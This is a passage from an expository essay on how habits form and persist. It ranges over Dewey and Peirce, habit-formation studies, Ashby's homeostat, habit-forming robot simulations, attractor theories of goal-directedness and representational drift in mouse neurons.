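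Chance determines where Pólya's urn settles, but the result of Peirce's game depends on which response stops the irritation. Peirce thought this explained how habits come to serve purposes. Yet if circumstances changed so that only a heart would stop the irritation, a pack that had lost all its hearts couldn't adapt. Peirce saw a related danger and insisted that habit must never remove chance entirely, because a cell that always had to respond the same way could never develop intelligence.

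### Dewey on habits as demands

In these models, a response occurs only when something calls for it, but the American philosopher John Dewey thought that habits also drive people to act. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he began with bad habits such as gambling, because people don't mistake these for neutral skills. A gambler's habit drives him to gamble despite his resolutions. Dewey concluded that all habits are "demands for certain kinds of activity" and that together they make up the self. On this view, Ruth's habit includes both the desire and the ability to check the column.

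If Dewey is right, a resolution alone can't replace a habit. A man with bad posture who tells himself to stand up straight will usually stand badly in a different way, and take the unfamiliar feeling as a sign of success. He has never stood properly, so he doesn't know what it is like and can't aim at it. Dewey's advice is that he stop thinking about his posture and find some other activity that keeps him out of the old position. Likewise, a heavy drinker who dwells on not drinking repeatedly cues himself to drink.

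Dewey also thought that a habit depends on its surroundings. An earlier chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct* compares habits to breathing, which needs air as much as it needs lungs. If Ruth's firm buys software that adds up the columns, she may stop checking them even though her own tendencies haven't changed.

Dewey called character "the interpenetration of habits". Situations overlap, so habits that people form in one situation affect what they do in others. Ruth's habit of checking sums may make her slower to sign papers she hasn't read, and this caution may strengthen her habit of checking. Dewey thought a habit gets its strength from this kind of support from other habits. He accepted that the support is never complete. Some people keep one standard for religion and another for politics, and in a weak character the habits alternate instead of supporting one another.

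This suggests that a habit with many connections should survive a change of job better than an isolated one. Dewey supported the idea with examples rather than measurements.

### How long habits take to form

In the best-known study of how long a habit takes to form, published in 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to choose a simple healthy act and do it every day in the same situation, such as after breakfast, for 12 weeks. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the act felt. The researchers fitted each person's ratings with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, and used it to estimate when the person would reach 95% of the final level. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted the curve well, the median was 66 days and the range was 18 to 254. The popular figure of 21 days comes from Maxwell Maltz's book *Psycho-Cybernetics*.

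The longest of these times are extrapolations, because the study lasted only 84 days. Someone could also reach 95% of a low final level and still have a weak habit. Later repetitions added less than earlier ones, as in the urn, but a questionnaire with a maximum score could produce the same pattern.

Lally and colleagues also found that missing one day made little difference. James, following the philosopher Alexander Bain, advised never allowing an exception until the new habit is secure. Bain was writing about moral habits, which have to overcome a strong temptation. A habit such as drinking a glass of water rarely does, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

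In *Time to Form a Habit* (2024), Singh, Murphy and colleagues reviewed 20 experimental studies of health habits, with a total of 2,601 participants. Only four of the studies reported how long habits took to form, and Lally's was one of them. Keller and colleagues, who studied healthy eating, found a median of 59 days, but only 23% of their participants reached the threshold for a habit. In an earlier study by Lally's group, people estimated that their habits had taken 91 days on average. Fournier and colleagues found that a daily stretching habit took an average of 106 days to form in the morning and 154 in the evening. These studies defined habits differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but all the averages are far above twenty-one days.

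Singh and colleagues combined the results of 12 studies and found that habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations during the interventions. That figure probably overstates the interventions' effect, because it compares scores before and after without a control group. An earlier review, which covered only physical activity but did use control groups, found a difference of 0.31. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies in their review as having a high risk of bias.

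The variation between people may be more informative than any average. *HabitWalk*, a trial of physical activity habits, also found that habit formation varied greatly between people and depended heavily on them repeating the behaviour after its cue.

People answering questionnaires about automaticity have to report on things they do without noticing. Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using records of behaviour: more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of hand-washing by hospital staff. They used machine learning to predict from the circumstances whether each person would act, and treated a habit as formed once the person's behaviour had mostly stopped becoming more predictable. Hand-washing habits typically took weeks to form, and gym habits took months. Hospital staff may have dozens of chances to wash their hands in a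 shift, while few people go to the gym more than once a day, so the number of repetitions needed to form each habit may differ less than the number of days.

Predictable behaviour isn't always automatic. Someone who decides every Monday to go to the gym is as predictable as someone who goes without thinking.

### Does the act still depend on its goal?

Ruth may check a column because she wants the right total and expects checking to produce it, or because seeing a column triggers the checking. As long as checking is useful, her behaviour will look the same either way. Psychologists tell the two apart by making the outcome worthless, a method they call *outcome devaluation*.

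In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or making it ill after eating it. The rat then gets the lever again, but no food arrives during this test, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing does. If it presses less than before, it was pressing to get the food. If it presses just as much, the lever itself seems to trigger the pressing.

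In a classic study of repetition published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets aversive. Rats that had earned 100 pellets during training now pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 carried on pressing. Pressing seems to have begun as a way to get food and, with practice, become a habit in the stricter sense that it no longer depended on wanting the food.

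Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to produce the same effect in people in five experiments, using both new and established tasks. None of the experiments showed that long training makes people's responses inflexible when an outcome loses its value.

People sometimes take out their own keys at a friend's door, so they clearly have some habits that don't depend on their goals. The failures may have occurred because the training was too short, since Lally's volunteers needed weeks or months to form even simple habits. Or the training may have created habits that participants overrode because they were paying attention. James's examples fit this second explanation, since they all involve people who weren't paying attention. An experimenter could test it by hurrying or distracting participants after long training and seeing whether the old responses come back.

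The studies of daily life don't show whether people would keep repeating an act once its outcome became worthless, because they measured only how automatic or predictable the act had become. A nurse who washes her hands at every ward door may still be doing it to protect her patients, and might stop within a day if she learned that washing didn't protect them.

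## Can a pattern of behaviour keep itself in existence?

Ruth's habit makes her check her columns, and the checking maintains the habit, which would eventually fade if she stopped. A loop like this can sustain itself, and researchers have built machines and simulations simple enough to show how. The oldest, by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, preserved a resting position and changed any behaviour that didn't lead back to it. In later ones, the behaviour itself persists.

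### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built his machine, the homeostat, in the 1940s from four electrical units. Each unit had a magnet on a pivot and sent the other three a current that grew as its magnet swung away from the centre. These currents pushed the other magnets, whose movements changed the currents they sent back. Dials set the strength and direction of each push. With some settings the magnets settled in the centre and returned there if someone moved them, but with others they swung further and further out.

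Ashby then let the machine change its own settings. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, each holding values taken from a table of random numbers. The switch moved again every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. In one test of a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the unit drove its own magnet outwards. Three new settings failed and the fourth brought the magnet back. After that nothing moved the switch, so the machine kept that setting.

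Ashby called this *ultrastability*. An ordinary stable system returns to its resting state after a push, while an ultrastable one also changes how it responds when its current response stops working. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backwards, the autopilot will roll the plane further over until the plane crashes. With enough time, a homeostat in its place would try other connections until one levelled the plane.

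The magnets' positions correspond to what Ashby called an animal's *essential variables*, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. He thought an animal changes its behaviour when one of these variables nears its limit, and stops changing it when some behaviour brings the variable back. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, does something similar. When an experimenter drops red grains on it, it bends aside, then reverses the current of water around its mouth, then shrinks into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. Changing behaviour in this way fails if the animal gets no signal that a limit is near. Ashby mentioned a seven-year-old girl who couldn't feel pain, and whose mother had several times found her leaning against a hot stove.

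The settings that the homeostat kept also depended on its surroundings. Ashby once joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together, and the machine found settings that kept it stable. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again. Ruth's honesty could depend in the same way on the strict auditors at the firm where she acquired it.

Di Paolo (2006) applies Ashby's idea to the artificial neurons of a simulated robot that steers towards lights. The essential variables are the activity levels of the neurons. If a neuron's activity leaves its normal range, the neuron's connections start to change. After Di Paolo swapped the robot's left and right vision, it at first steered away from lights, but its connections kept changing until it approached them again. No neuron's normal range was defined in terms of light. The old behaviour returned because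 Di Paolo had used simulated evolution to select robots whose neurons stayed within their normal ranges when the robots approached lights.

### How long adaptation takes

The homeostat had a serious weakness as a model of a learner. If it adapted to one set of conditions and then to another, it lost the first adaptation and had to start again. When Ashby reversed one of its connections from time to time, it settled only when it reached a setting that was stable with the connection in either direction.

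He calculated how long such a search would take. Suppose a random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the chances are independent. If the machine tries ten settings a second, it will take about a second to find one that suits a single environment. A setting that suits three environments turns up once in a thousand tries, and one that suits twenty turns up once in 10²⁰ tries.

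The wait grows so quickly because the machine loses every partial success each time it fails. The wait would be far shorter if a separate part of the machine dealt with each environment and kept its own setting once it had found a good one. The table gives average times at the same odds, and its last column shows the times when the parts search one after another.

| Environments | One setting must suit all | Separate parts, each keeping its success |
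|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 3 | 100 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 320 billion years | 20 seconds |

If the twenty parts searched at the same time, they would finish in about 3.5 seconds.

Ashby concluded that a brain can't be one large homeostat, and that its parts must be able to work independently at least some of the time. He gave the example of a learner driver who can barely keep the car straight and veers towards the pavement whenever she changes gear. Once she is skilled, changing gear no longer affects her steering.

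Dewey thought that habits gain strength from their connections with other habits, but Ashby's arithmetic shows that these connections also have a drawback. If every one of Ruth's habits depended on all the others, she couldn't learn a new accounting program without risking her honesty.

### Systems that make their own parts

An unplugged homeostat stays in one piece, but a cell that stops working falls apart. Maturana and Varela built their theory of autopoiesis on this difference in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system produces the parts that produce it, including a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to keep making it.

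In 1974 Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of the idea. A catalyst turns loose particles into links, which join into a closed chain around it. The links decay at random, and the chain lasts only because the catalyst keeps producing new ones to fill the gaps. Those new links stay close enough to do so only because the chain keeps them from drifting away.

Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch extended this idea to the mind in 1991. Their *enactive* approach holds that perception and thought grow out of an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, rather than from calculations on an inner picture of them. Later enactivists applied the approach to habits. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (Woolford and Egbert, 2022) describes a habit as a structure of activity that is precarious (it would disappear if left alone)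 but lasts by repeatedly recreating the conditions for its own performance.

People walking across a lawn wear the grass into a path. The bare ground attracts more walkers, who keep it bare, but the grass grows back wherever people stop walking. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, nobody permanently removes a ball, so the red balls added during a long run of red would still be there even if the drawing stopped for a century.

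Ruth's habit of checking is only partly like a cell. It has no membrane, and it doesn't build the brain or hands it needs. It sustains itself only in the sense that it preserves one arrangement of a body that other processes keep alive.

### A robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated a robot that wears paths of this kind, much as James imagined nerve currents do in the brain. The paths run through the robot's possible combinations of sensor readings and motor speeds. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has one sensor reading and one motor speed at any moment, so its state is a point on a square, and its behaviour is the line the point traces.

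As the point moves, the robot records *nodes*. Each node stores a place on the square, the point's direction and speed there, and a weight. When the point later comes near old nodes, they make the motors change as the motors did when those nodes were recorded. They also influence the motors so as to pull the point towards the nodes, which tends to bring the robot back if it has strayed from a familiar path. Closer and heavier nodes have more influence.

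A new node starts with weight 0, which in this model means normal influence, not none. Its weight then changes at the rate

−1 + 10d

where d measures how close the robot's present state is to the node. At the node itself d is 1. It falls to a half at a distance of about 3% of a sensor's full range, and is practically 0 at 10%.

The node therefore loses 1 unit of weight per unit of time while the robot is elsewhere and gains 9 while the robot is there. If the robot spends a fraction f of its time at the node, the weight changes at an average rate of 9f − (1 − f) = 10f − 1. This is zero when f = 1/10, so a node keeps its weight only if the robot spends about a tenth of its time there. If the robot only passes near the node, where d is a half, the fraction needed is a fifth.

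A node that gets no visits loses half its influence in about 440 units of time. This favours short loops, because a robot on a long loop spends little time near any one node. But the robot also adds new nodes wherever the existing ones are sparse or weak. A longer loop can therefore persist if the robot keeps adding nodes along it, and the habit then outlasts the nodes that first produced it.

Egbert and Barandiaran ran three experiments. In the first, the robot could only move back and forth along a line with a light on it. An outside controller made it swing on one side of the light for 20 units of time and then handed control to the nodes. The robot kept swinging at about the same speed, width and distance from the light. When the researchers later returned it to its starting place, it quickly resumed the same swing, so the habit passed a recovery test. The robot could not have learned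 some other behaviours. For example, if the controller had made it swing widely for ten seconds and narrowly for the next ten, the robot couldn't have reproduced the change, because nothing in its sensors or motors indicated when to switch.

The second robot had two wheels and two light sensors. During 100 units of training, the researchers made it drive straight to the light, wriggle towards it or avoid it, moving it to a random place every 50 units. In each case the robot kept the behaviour it had learned, including the wriggle. The behaviour lasted longer than the original nodes could have stayed effective without visits, so it was maintaining the nodes that produced it.

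In the third experiment the robot had no training. The researchers gave it 5,000 nodes placed along random paths, then started it repeatedly from random positions. It settled into repetitive movements, which the researchers sorted by eye into five groups. In one group, it drove round the light in a square with rounded corners. Other robots, with different random nodes, formed habits that kept them away from the light. No one had rewarded any of these movements. They lasted because, given the robot's body and surroundings, they led back to where they began.

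Some habits led to other habits instead. One robot turned in a tight loop that brought it slightly closer to the light each time, until it reached a region where other nodes took over and a different habit began. A pattern can therefore strengthen itself with each repetition and still not be an attractor, if it also gradually moves the system away.

The researchers built the tendency to repeat into the model's rule, and they call the model a proof of concept. It shows that such a rule is enough to produce behaviour that sustains itself, but not whether animals follow anything like it.

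A follow-up, Egbert and Barandiaran's *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), compared robots that could see a moving source with otherwise identical robots that could only hear it. Across 50 runs of each kind, robots with the same sense moved their motors in more similar ways than robots with different senses. The body therefore helps determine which habits can last, even when the learning rule is the same.

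In this version, a node has no effect once its weight reaches zero. But one seeing robot formed a habit at around time 250, dropped it, and took it up again at around time 1,250. The habit's nodes had enough weight left to last through the gap, and the few repetitions that followed preserved them until near the end of the run. The researchers had picked this robot out of ten because it showed a variety of habits and returned to old ones. Some of the others soon settled into a single pattern and never left it.

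Critics had objected that we can't learn much about intelligence from robots this simple, because intelligence seems to need a growing network of habits. Woolford and Egbert responded by linking several habit-forming units so that each one prepares for the next. They compare this to bouncing a basketball, where pushing the ball down, getting ready for it and receiving it each make the next step possible. In their robot, a movement grows stronger if it supports the sequence and weaker if it doesn't. The robot learned to tell different objects apart this way. But the researchers designed the network in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that one could form by itself.

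### Is having a goal just having an attractor?

Ashby wrote that isolated systems with fixed laws "go towards states of equilibrium", and that these states resist disturbance. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the first claim an overstatement, because some chaotic systems move through nearly all their possible states. It suggests that much of Ashby's theory could still hold if "equilibrium" were replaced with "attractor".

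One could go further and treat the state to which a system returns as its goal. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *HOMEOSTAT*, the values that Ashby's machine maintained can be read as goals in this sense. Francis Heylighen turned the idea into a general theory in 2023. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as holding that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) similarly defines an "optimizing system" as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad basin, despite disturbances on the way.

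The theory doesn't require anyone to look for a representation of the goal inside the system, and it explains why a goal-directed system can reach the same end from many starting points. The requirement that the target set be small also correctly excludes death from an animal's goals. Animals reach death from every state they can be in, and no disturbance postpones it for ever, but death is not a small target because an animal's matter can be arranged in vastly more ways when it is dead than when it is alive.

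A ball in a bowl is harder to exclude, since it reliably returns to the bottom. Heylighen thought the ball doesn't show what we would intuitively call goal-directedness, so he excluded it by limiting goals to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continual supply of energy to keep going. *Defining optimization* accepts that most definitions of optimization would count such cases and labels them "boring optimization", but neither it nor Heylighen explains what the ball lacks.

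James gave a better answer by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings rush towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they simply press against it. When a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or looks for another way round. An agent with a goal should change its means in this way when circumstances change. The ball in the bowl has only one means of reaching the bottom, so it stays behind any small ridge in its way.

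Lenia, a simulated world, is a useful test of this answer. Each cell of its grid holds a number between 0 and 1, and the cell's next number depends on a weighted average of the cells around it. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they glide across the grid. Cool and colleagues placed four creatures in ten environments with blind regions, which sent no information to the surrounding cells, and started each creature in 360 different directions. Entering a blind region could destroy a creature, but three of the four tended to turn away or travel along the edge. The fourth usually died. The researchers named the behaviour "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown, though nothing in the rules represents danger.

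They then blotted out tiny patches of each creature, one at a time, to see how the turning worked. Blotting out a patch on one side generally made the creature turn towards the other. A creature that survived returned to its old shape, but often not to its old direction of travel, because the rules treat all directions alike and so nothing restored the original one. Large turns happened only when the creature had become badly distorted and taken a long time to recover. The patches that caused these turns lay next to the patches that killed it.

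Unlike the ball, some of the creatures get round obstacles. If they have a goal, it seems to be keeping their shape, as Cool and colleagues suggest, because that is what they return to. Avoiding blind regions is a side effect. The researchers note that the creatures could just as well have turned towards the danger. A creature that did so would have the same kind of attractor but would soon die. Heylighen's condition would exclude Lenia because Lenia has no energy, whereas Cool and colleagues would rather put balls, Lenia creatures and people on a single scale. A scale seems more useful than a strict boundary, as long as it measures both how many kinds of obstacle a system can get round and how reliably it returns.

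Even so, having a goal can't be the same as having an attractor. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compasses, which is impossible. They had a goal, but no process could have led them to it. A defender of the theory could say that their attractor was the activity of trying, but that activity was not what they wanted to achieve. Conversely, the lever-pressing of Adams's overtrained rats was a stable pattern that no longer served its original goal.

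Lenia's basins of attraction never change, but learning can change the basins of a system that learns. The robot's nodes show how a behaviour can preserve the basin it depends on, and how it can wear out.

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, makes a broader claim about anything that lasts. To remain a fish, a fish has to stay within the range of states typical of fish, nearly all of them in water. Friston calls other states surprising, meaning that a statistical model of the fish gives them a low probability p. Surprise is measured as −log p, and *free energy* is a quantity that is never lower than surprise and is easier to calculate. According to the principle, any system that lasts, and has a boundary through which all influences between inside and outside must pass, will behave as if it were minimising free energy, and so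 as if its internal states were inferring the causes of what reaches it. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed with counterexamples that crucial steps in the original mathematical argument fail without extra assumptions. A year later Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that among simple linear systems the principle's conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which excluded most systems whose effects on their surroundings differ from their surroundings' effects on them. Friston and his colleagues have replied to critics and revised the principle. But even if it were proved flawlessly, the principle would only give us a way to describe a system that we already assume lasts, and we would still need to find out what makes it last.

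### Good habits and bad ones

A harmful habit like smoking sustains itself at least as well as a good one like honesty. Each cigarette strengthens the urge for the next, and the smoker gets to know the places and people associated with smoking. If a habit is judged only by whether it continues, addiction counts as a complete success. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm the organism that has it, and their robot's rule does not distinguish useful loops from harmful ones. Woolford and Egbert add that what keeps a pattern of activity going may directly oppose what keeps the body alive.

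Susana Ramírez-Vizcaya and Tom Froese, themselves enactivists, raised this problem in 2019. They replied that it arises only if we consider habits one at a time, because a person's habits form a network and each depends on the survival of the whole. They defined a bad habit as one that perpetuates itself but seriously harms the person's well-being by overriding other habits that the situation calls for. For example, a father who goes out for a drink when his daughter is waiting at the school gate has let one habit override another.

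This reply describes many addictions well, and it suggests that changing someone's surroundings should sometimes weaken a habit that willpower can't. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or other opiates in Vietnam, and found that only about 5% of them were addicted again within a year of coming home. Their surroundings at home no longer supported the habit, but the army had also made them stop using drugs before they left Vietnam, so the change of place may not fully explain the result.

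The reply is less convincing as an account of what makes a habit bad. Suppose the father loses custody of his daughter, drops the friends who worry about him and takes a job in a bar. Fewer of his habits now conflict with his drinking, and some support it. His network of habits has become more coherent and probably more stable. We can still say that his drinking harms his well-being, but to say so we need an idea of well-being that doesn't come from the fact that his habits keep one another going.

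## How can behaviour stay the same while the parts that produce it change?

Egbert and Barandiaran's robot could keep a habit after the nodes that first produced it had worn out, because it kept adding new ones. Brains may do something similar. Ruth's brain contains tens of billions of nerve cells, or *neurons*, which signal to one another across connections called *synapses*. Many synapses form and disappear within days or weeks. Neuroscientists used to assume that a stable skill depends on a stable set of neurons, so Ruth would use the same cells to add up a column of figures this year as last year. They could test this properly only once they had microscopes that let them find the same neurons in a living animal day after day.

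### Mice in a maze

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues followed neurons in five mice for about a month. Each mouse ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were either black or white, and further on they looked the same on every run. At the junction, the mouse had to turn right if the first walls had been black and left if they had been white. The mice had learned the task before the recordings began and performed it almost perfectly for most of the month.

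The researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area that seems to help turn what an animal sees into what it does. They suppressed this area during some runs in a separate group of trained mice. Correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance, and the effect was similar weeks after the mice had mastered the task. The mice therefore seem to have needed the area, though suppressing one area can disturb its neighbours.

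On any given day, the activity of about 29% of the active neurons indicated, better than chance, which kind of run the mouse was on. But these were largely different neurons from week to week, and only about 2% were informative on every day the researchers could identify them. After about twenty days, a neuron whose activity had clearly matched some feature of the task or the mouse's behaviour was more likely to have lost or changed that role than to have kept it. But only about 5% of neurons switched from firing more on one kind of run to firing more on the other.

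Meanwhile, across the whole population, a similar share of neurons was active at each point in the maze from day to day. The mice also did well on their first few runs each morning, so they were not relearning the task each day. Neuroscientists call this gradual change in what neurons respond to *representational drift*.

The mice resemble the toy device whose p and q could keep changing as long as their product stayed at 6, but nobody had arranged for the mice's neurons to keep anything constant. Their behaviour could have stayed the same because the neural changes cancelled out, because something corrected for them, or because the parts that mattered most changed least.

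### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a later stage of the brain adds up the activity of two neurons, x1 + x2, and the mouse turns right when the total is 4. If the activity shifts from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the total is still 4 and the mouse turns right. If it shifts from (3, 1) to (3, 2) instead, the total changes to 5. The readout is *redundant*, meaning that many states of the neurons give the same output. The changes that don't affect the output make up the readout's *null space*.

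If the readout is a single total, half of the independent directions of change in two neurons don't affect it. With a hundred neurons, 99 out of 100 don't. Driscoll and colleagues pointed out that changes in a large population will therefore mostly leave the readout unaffected, even if nothing steers them.

But redundancy only slows the drift. Suppose the readout is the average of 100 neurons, and each neuron's activity changes by an independent random amount of about 1 at every step, like Ruth's standards in the example with a = 1. After 100 steps, a single neuron is typically 10 away from where it began, while the average is only 1 away. After 10,000 steps, the average is 10 away too. The average takes a hundred times as long to drift as far as a single neuron, but it keeps drifting because nothing pulls it back.

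Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used recordings from four of Driscoll's mice to test how far redundancy could account for stable behaviour. They built decoders, which estimate a mouse's position in the maze, speed and heading from a weighted sum of its neurons' activity. A decoder fitted to one day's recordings did worse on other days, and its accuracy fell further as the gap between days grew. The researchers then found a single set of weights that worked across a series of sessions spanning one to two weeks. These weights recovered the mouse's movements fairly well, though significantly less well than weights fitted afresh each day.

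The fixed weights also worked much better with the real drift than with simulated random drift of the same size, which soon made the decoder fail. For three of the four mice, the researchers could match the real results by confining the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 independent directions, about a fifth of the total. So something in the brain seems to limit how the population changes. But the real drift affected the directions that carry information about position more than chance would predict, and Rule and colleagues concluded that it would eventually ruin any readout with fixed weights. Redundancy could therefore preserve a mouse's behaviour for days, but probably not for its whole life.

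### A readout that keeps up

If the readout can also change, it could follow the drift. Rule and colleagues calculated how much it would have to change, whatever the mechanism, and found that changing its weights by roughly 12 to 25% per session was enough to match decoders fitted afresh each day.

They also tried a simple learning rule that a real synapse might follow, in which each weight changes according to its present value and the latest error. With changes of about 10% a day, this rule did about as well as the best fixed weights for the whole period. Under random drift, it would have needed changes of 93% a day to do as well. These figures probably overstate how much the weights in a real brain would have to change, because the decoders used only 100 to 200 neurons, and a typical neuron in the cortex has at least ten times as many inputs. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from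 different mice, the necessary change fell below 4% a day.

This rule needs a signal that the readout is wrong. A mouse that turns the wrong way gets no reward, but most of what a brain does has no such check. In *Self-Healing Neural Codes*, Rule and O'Leary (2021) explored how a readout might track drift without an external error signal. They combined *Hebbian* learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, with processes that keep each neuron's overall activity steady.

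A simplified case shows why this could work. Suppose a readout neuron fires at the start of the maze because ten other neurons do. Then one of the ten stops firing there and a new neuron starts. The other nine still make the readout neuron fire in the right place, so it fires together with the new neuron and the connection between them strengthens. After many such replacements, none of the original ten may be left, yet the readout neuron still fires at the start of the maze. Whitehead's chain of events lacked this kind of mutual correction.

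The remedy has limits. If nine of the ten neurons changed roles overnight, the remaining one could not train their replacements. Without any outside check, the readout could also slowly come to represent a slightly different place, with its inputs adjusting to match.

Driscoll and colleagues suggested that an animal might lose an association if it went a long time without practising it, because without repair the readout would fall behind the drift. Yet Houdin kept most of his juggling skill for decades with hardly any practice. Either the neurons behind his juggling drifted very little, or his brain kept the connections up to date in some other way, perhaps by reactivating old patterns during sleep.

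Repair may be easier when many neurons rise and fall in activity together, because the activity of a hundred neurons may then vary in only a few independent ways. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated a readout that continually updates its estimate of these shared patterns and adjusts its weights only along them. They proved that its error stays within bounds if the patterns change slowly compared with the speed of tracking. Their rule uses an explicit error signal and information that a single synapse would not have, so the result shows that this kind of repair is possible in principle, but not how a brain would do it.

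Recordings hint that neurons may help to keep one another's roles stable. In *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026) analysed the recordings from Driscoll's mice and a second set from the visual cortex. Neurons that shared more of their information with the rest of the population tended to have more stable roles, even after the researchers allowed for how strongly each neuron responded. Shared connections might let other neurons correct one whose role starts to change. These neurons may also, as Heiney and colleagues suggest, respond to features that matter in many tasks and so have less freedom to change.

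### Did the neurons change, or what reached them?

A neuron's responses can change even if its connections stay the same. For example, a mouse's neurons may respond differently on Friday than on Monday because the mouse is sleepier or is looking at a different part of the wall.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, found that changes in behaviour explain much of the apparent drift in one well-known collection of recordings. Mice had watched the same 30-second film many times, in two blocks more than an hour apart. Between blocks, responses in the visual cortex changed most in the mice whose pupil size had changed most, a sign that their alertness had changed. Responses stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour stayed much the same. These changes took place over hours, so they don't show whether behaviour also explains drift over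 weeks.

Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, covered a longer period, tracking the eyes of fourteen adults who looked freely at photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. The more time passed between two sessions, the more each person changed where they looked in the same photograph. The researchers then gave the photographs to an artificial vision network, dimming the parts that each person had not looked at. The network's activity drifted from session to session although its connections never changed, so changes in gaze are enough to produce something that looks like drift. The study can't show how much of the drift in real brains comes from changes in gaze, because it didn't record neurons.

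A cell's *excitability*, or how readily it fires, can also change while its synapses stay the same. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated networks in which neighbouring neurons inhibit one another. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, and they begin to respond to inputs that it used to respond to, so their preferences seem to change. In a network of 2,592 neurons, small random changes in excitability made neurons start and stop responding at about the rate Driscoll had observed, while a readout with fixed weights kept working.

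This result weakens the case for constant repair. When Haimerl and Machens fitted a decoder to one day's activity in a sample of their simulated neurons, it failed on later days, as Rule's decoders had, even though the network's true readout still worked. A decoder that a scientist fits to a few hundred neurons can therefore go out of date even if the brain's own readout has not. However, the model assumes connections that are well arranged to compensate for changes in excitability, and it is unknown whether the parietal cortex has them. Measuring how far neurons' preferences move could distinguish the two explanations, because changes in excitability can shift a preference only by a limited amount, while random changes in synapses could eventually reverse it.

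Better measurements suggest that changes in behaviour explain only part of the change in neural activity. Driscoll and colleagues had already accounted for how their mice ran, and found that it explained little of the change. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), Peters, Hope and colleagues used far more data, from over 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked round a figure-of-eight maze in sessions spread over 47 days. A robotic frame held each mouse's head and recorded its position, speed, acceleration and the force it applied. The similarity in neural activity between two sessions fell to about 37% of its starting value over 9.5 sessions, or roughly 33 days. After the researchers removed the part of the activity that these measures could explain, the same fall took about 40 days.

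Most of the drift remained. But the mice's circumstances were not quite constant, because the experimenters moved the reward from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session. The frame also did not record where the mice were looking.

Peters and colleagues also found that the drift resembled a rotation. When you turn a map on a table, the distances between towns stay the same, but "up" no longer means north. In the mice, places that had produced similar activity continued to do so while the individual neurons changed. A readout of this activity would have to rotate with it to keep working. Drift in the four brain areas they studied also tended to rise and fall together from session to session, which might make it easier for the areas to stay coordinated.

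An experiment on the visual cortex makes it harder to attribute all changes in neural responses to the mouse's behaviour or to recording errors. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (Marks and Goard, 2021), mice watched moving stripes and a short film once a week for five to seven weeks. Responses to the stripes hardly changed, while responses to the film drifted, even in neurons that responded to both. If the researchers had lost track of neurons, or if the neurons had simply become less excitable, the recorded responses to both should have changed. The researchers also reported that eye movements did not explain the difference.

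Representational drift probably has several causes, and some of it would probably remain even if mice behaved identically every day. Neurons' activity does change, but it is less certain how much the brain has to repair. The responses to the stripes also show that not everything drifts, so a brain may keep some responses steady and leave others free to change.

### Protecting what matters

Repair lets the parts change and then compensates for the changes. A learner could instead make the important parts harder to change. A brain could do this by giving some synapses more of the resistance to change that James saw in plastic materials.

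There is some evidence that memories go through a stage of this kind. According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (Zaki and Cai, 2024), drugs that stop cells from making new proteins can disrupt a memory if an animal receives them within about six hours of learning, but not later. This suggests that the memory settles during those hours, although researchers have debated whether the drugs' side effects explain some of the results.

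No single rate of change makes synapses good at both learning and remembering. If every new experience has a 10% chance of overwriting a given synapse, the synapse will probably lose what it stored within seven experiences. If the chance is only 0.1%, the memory will probably last for nearly 700 experiences, but each new experience will change only about one synapse in a thousand, so the animal will learn very little from it.

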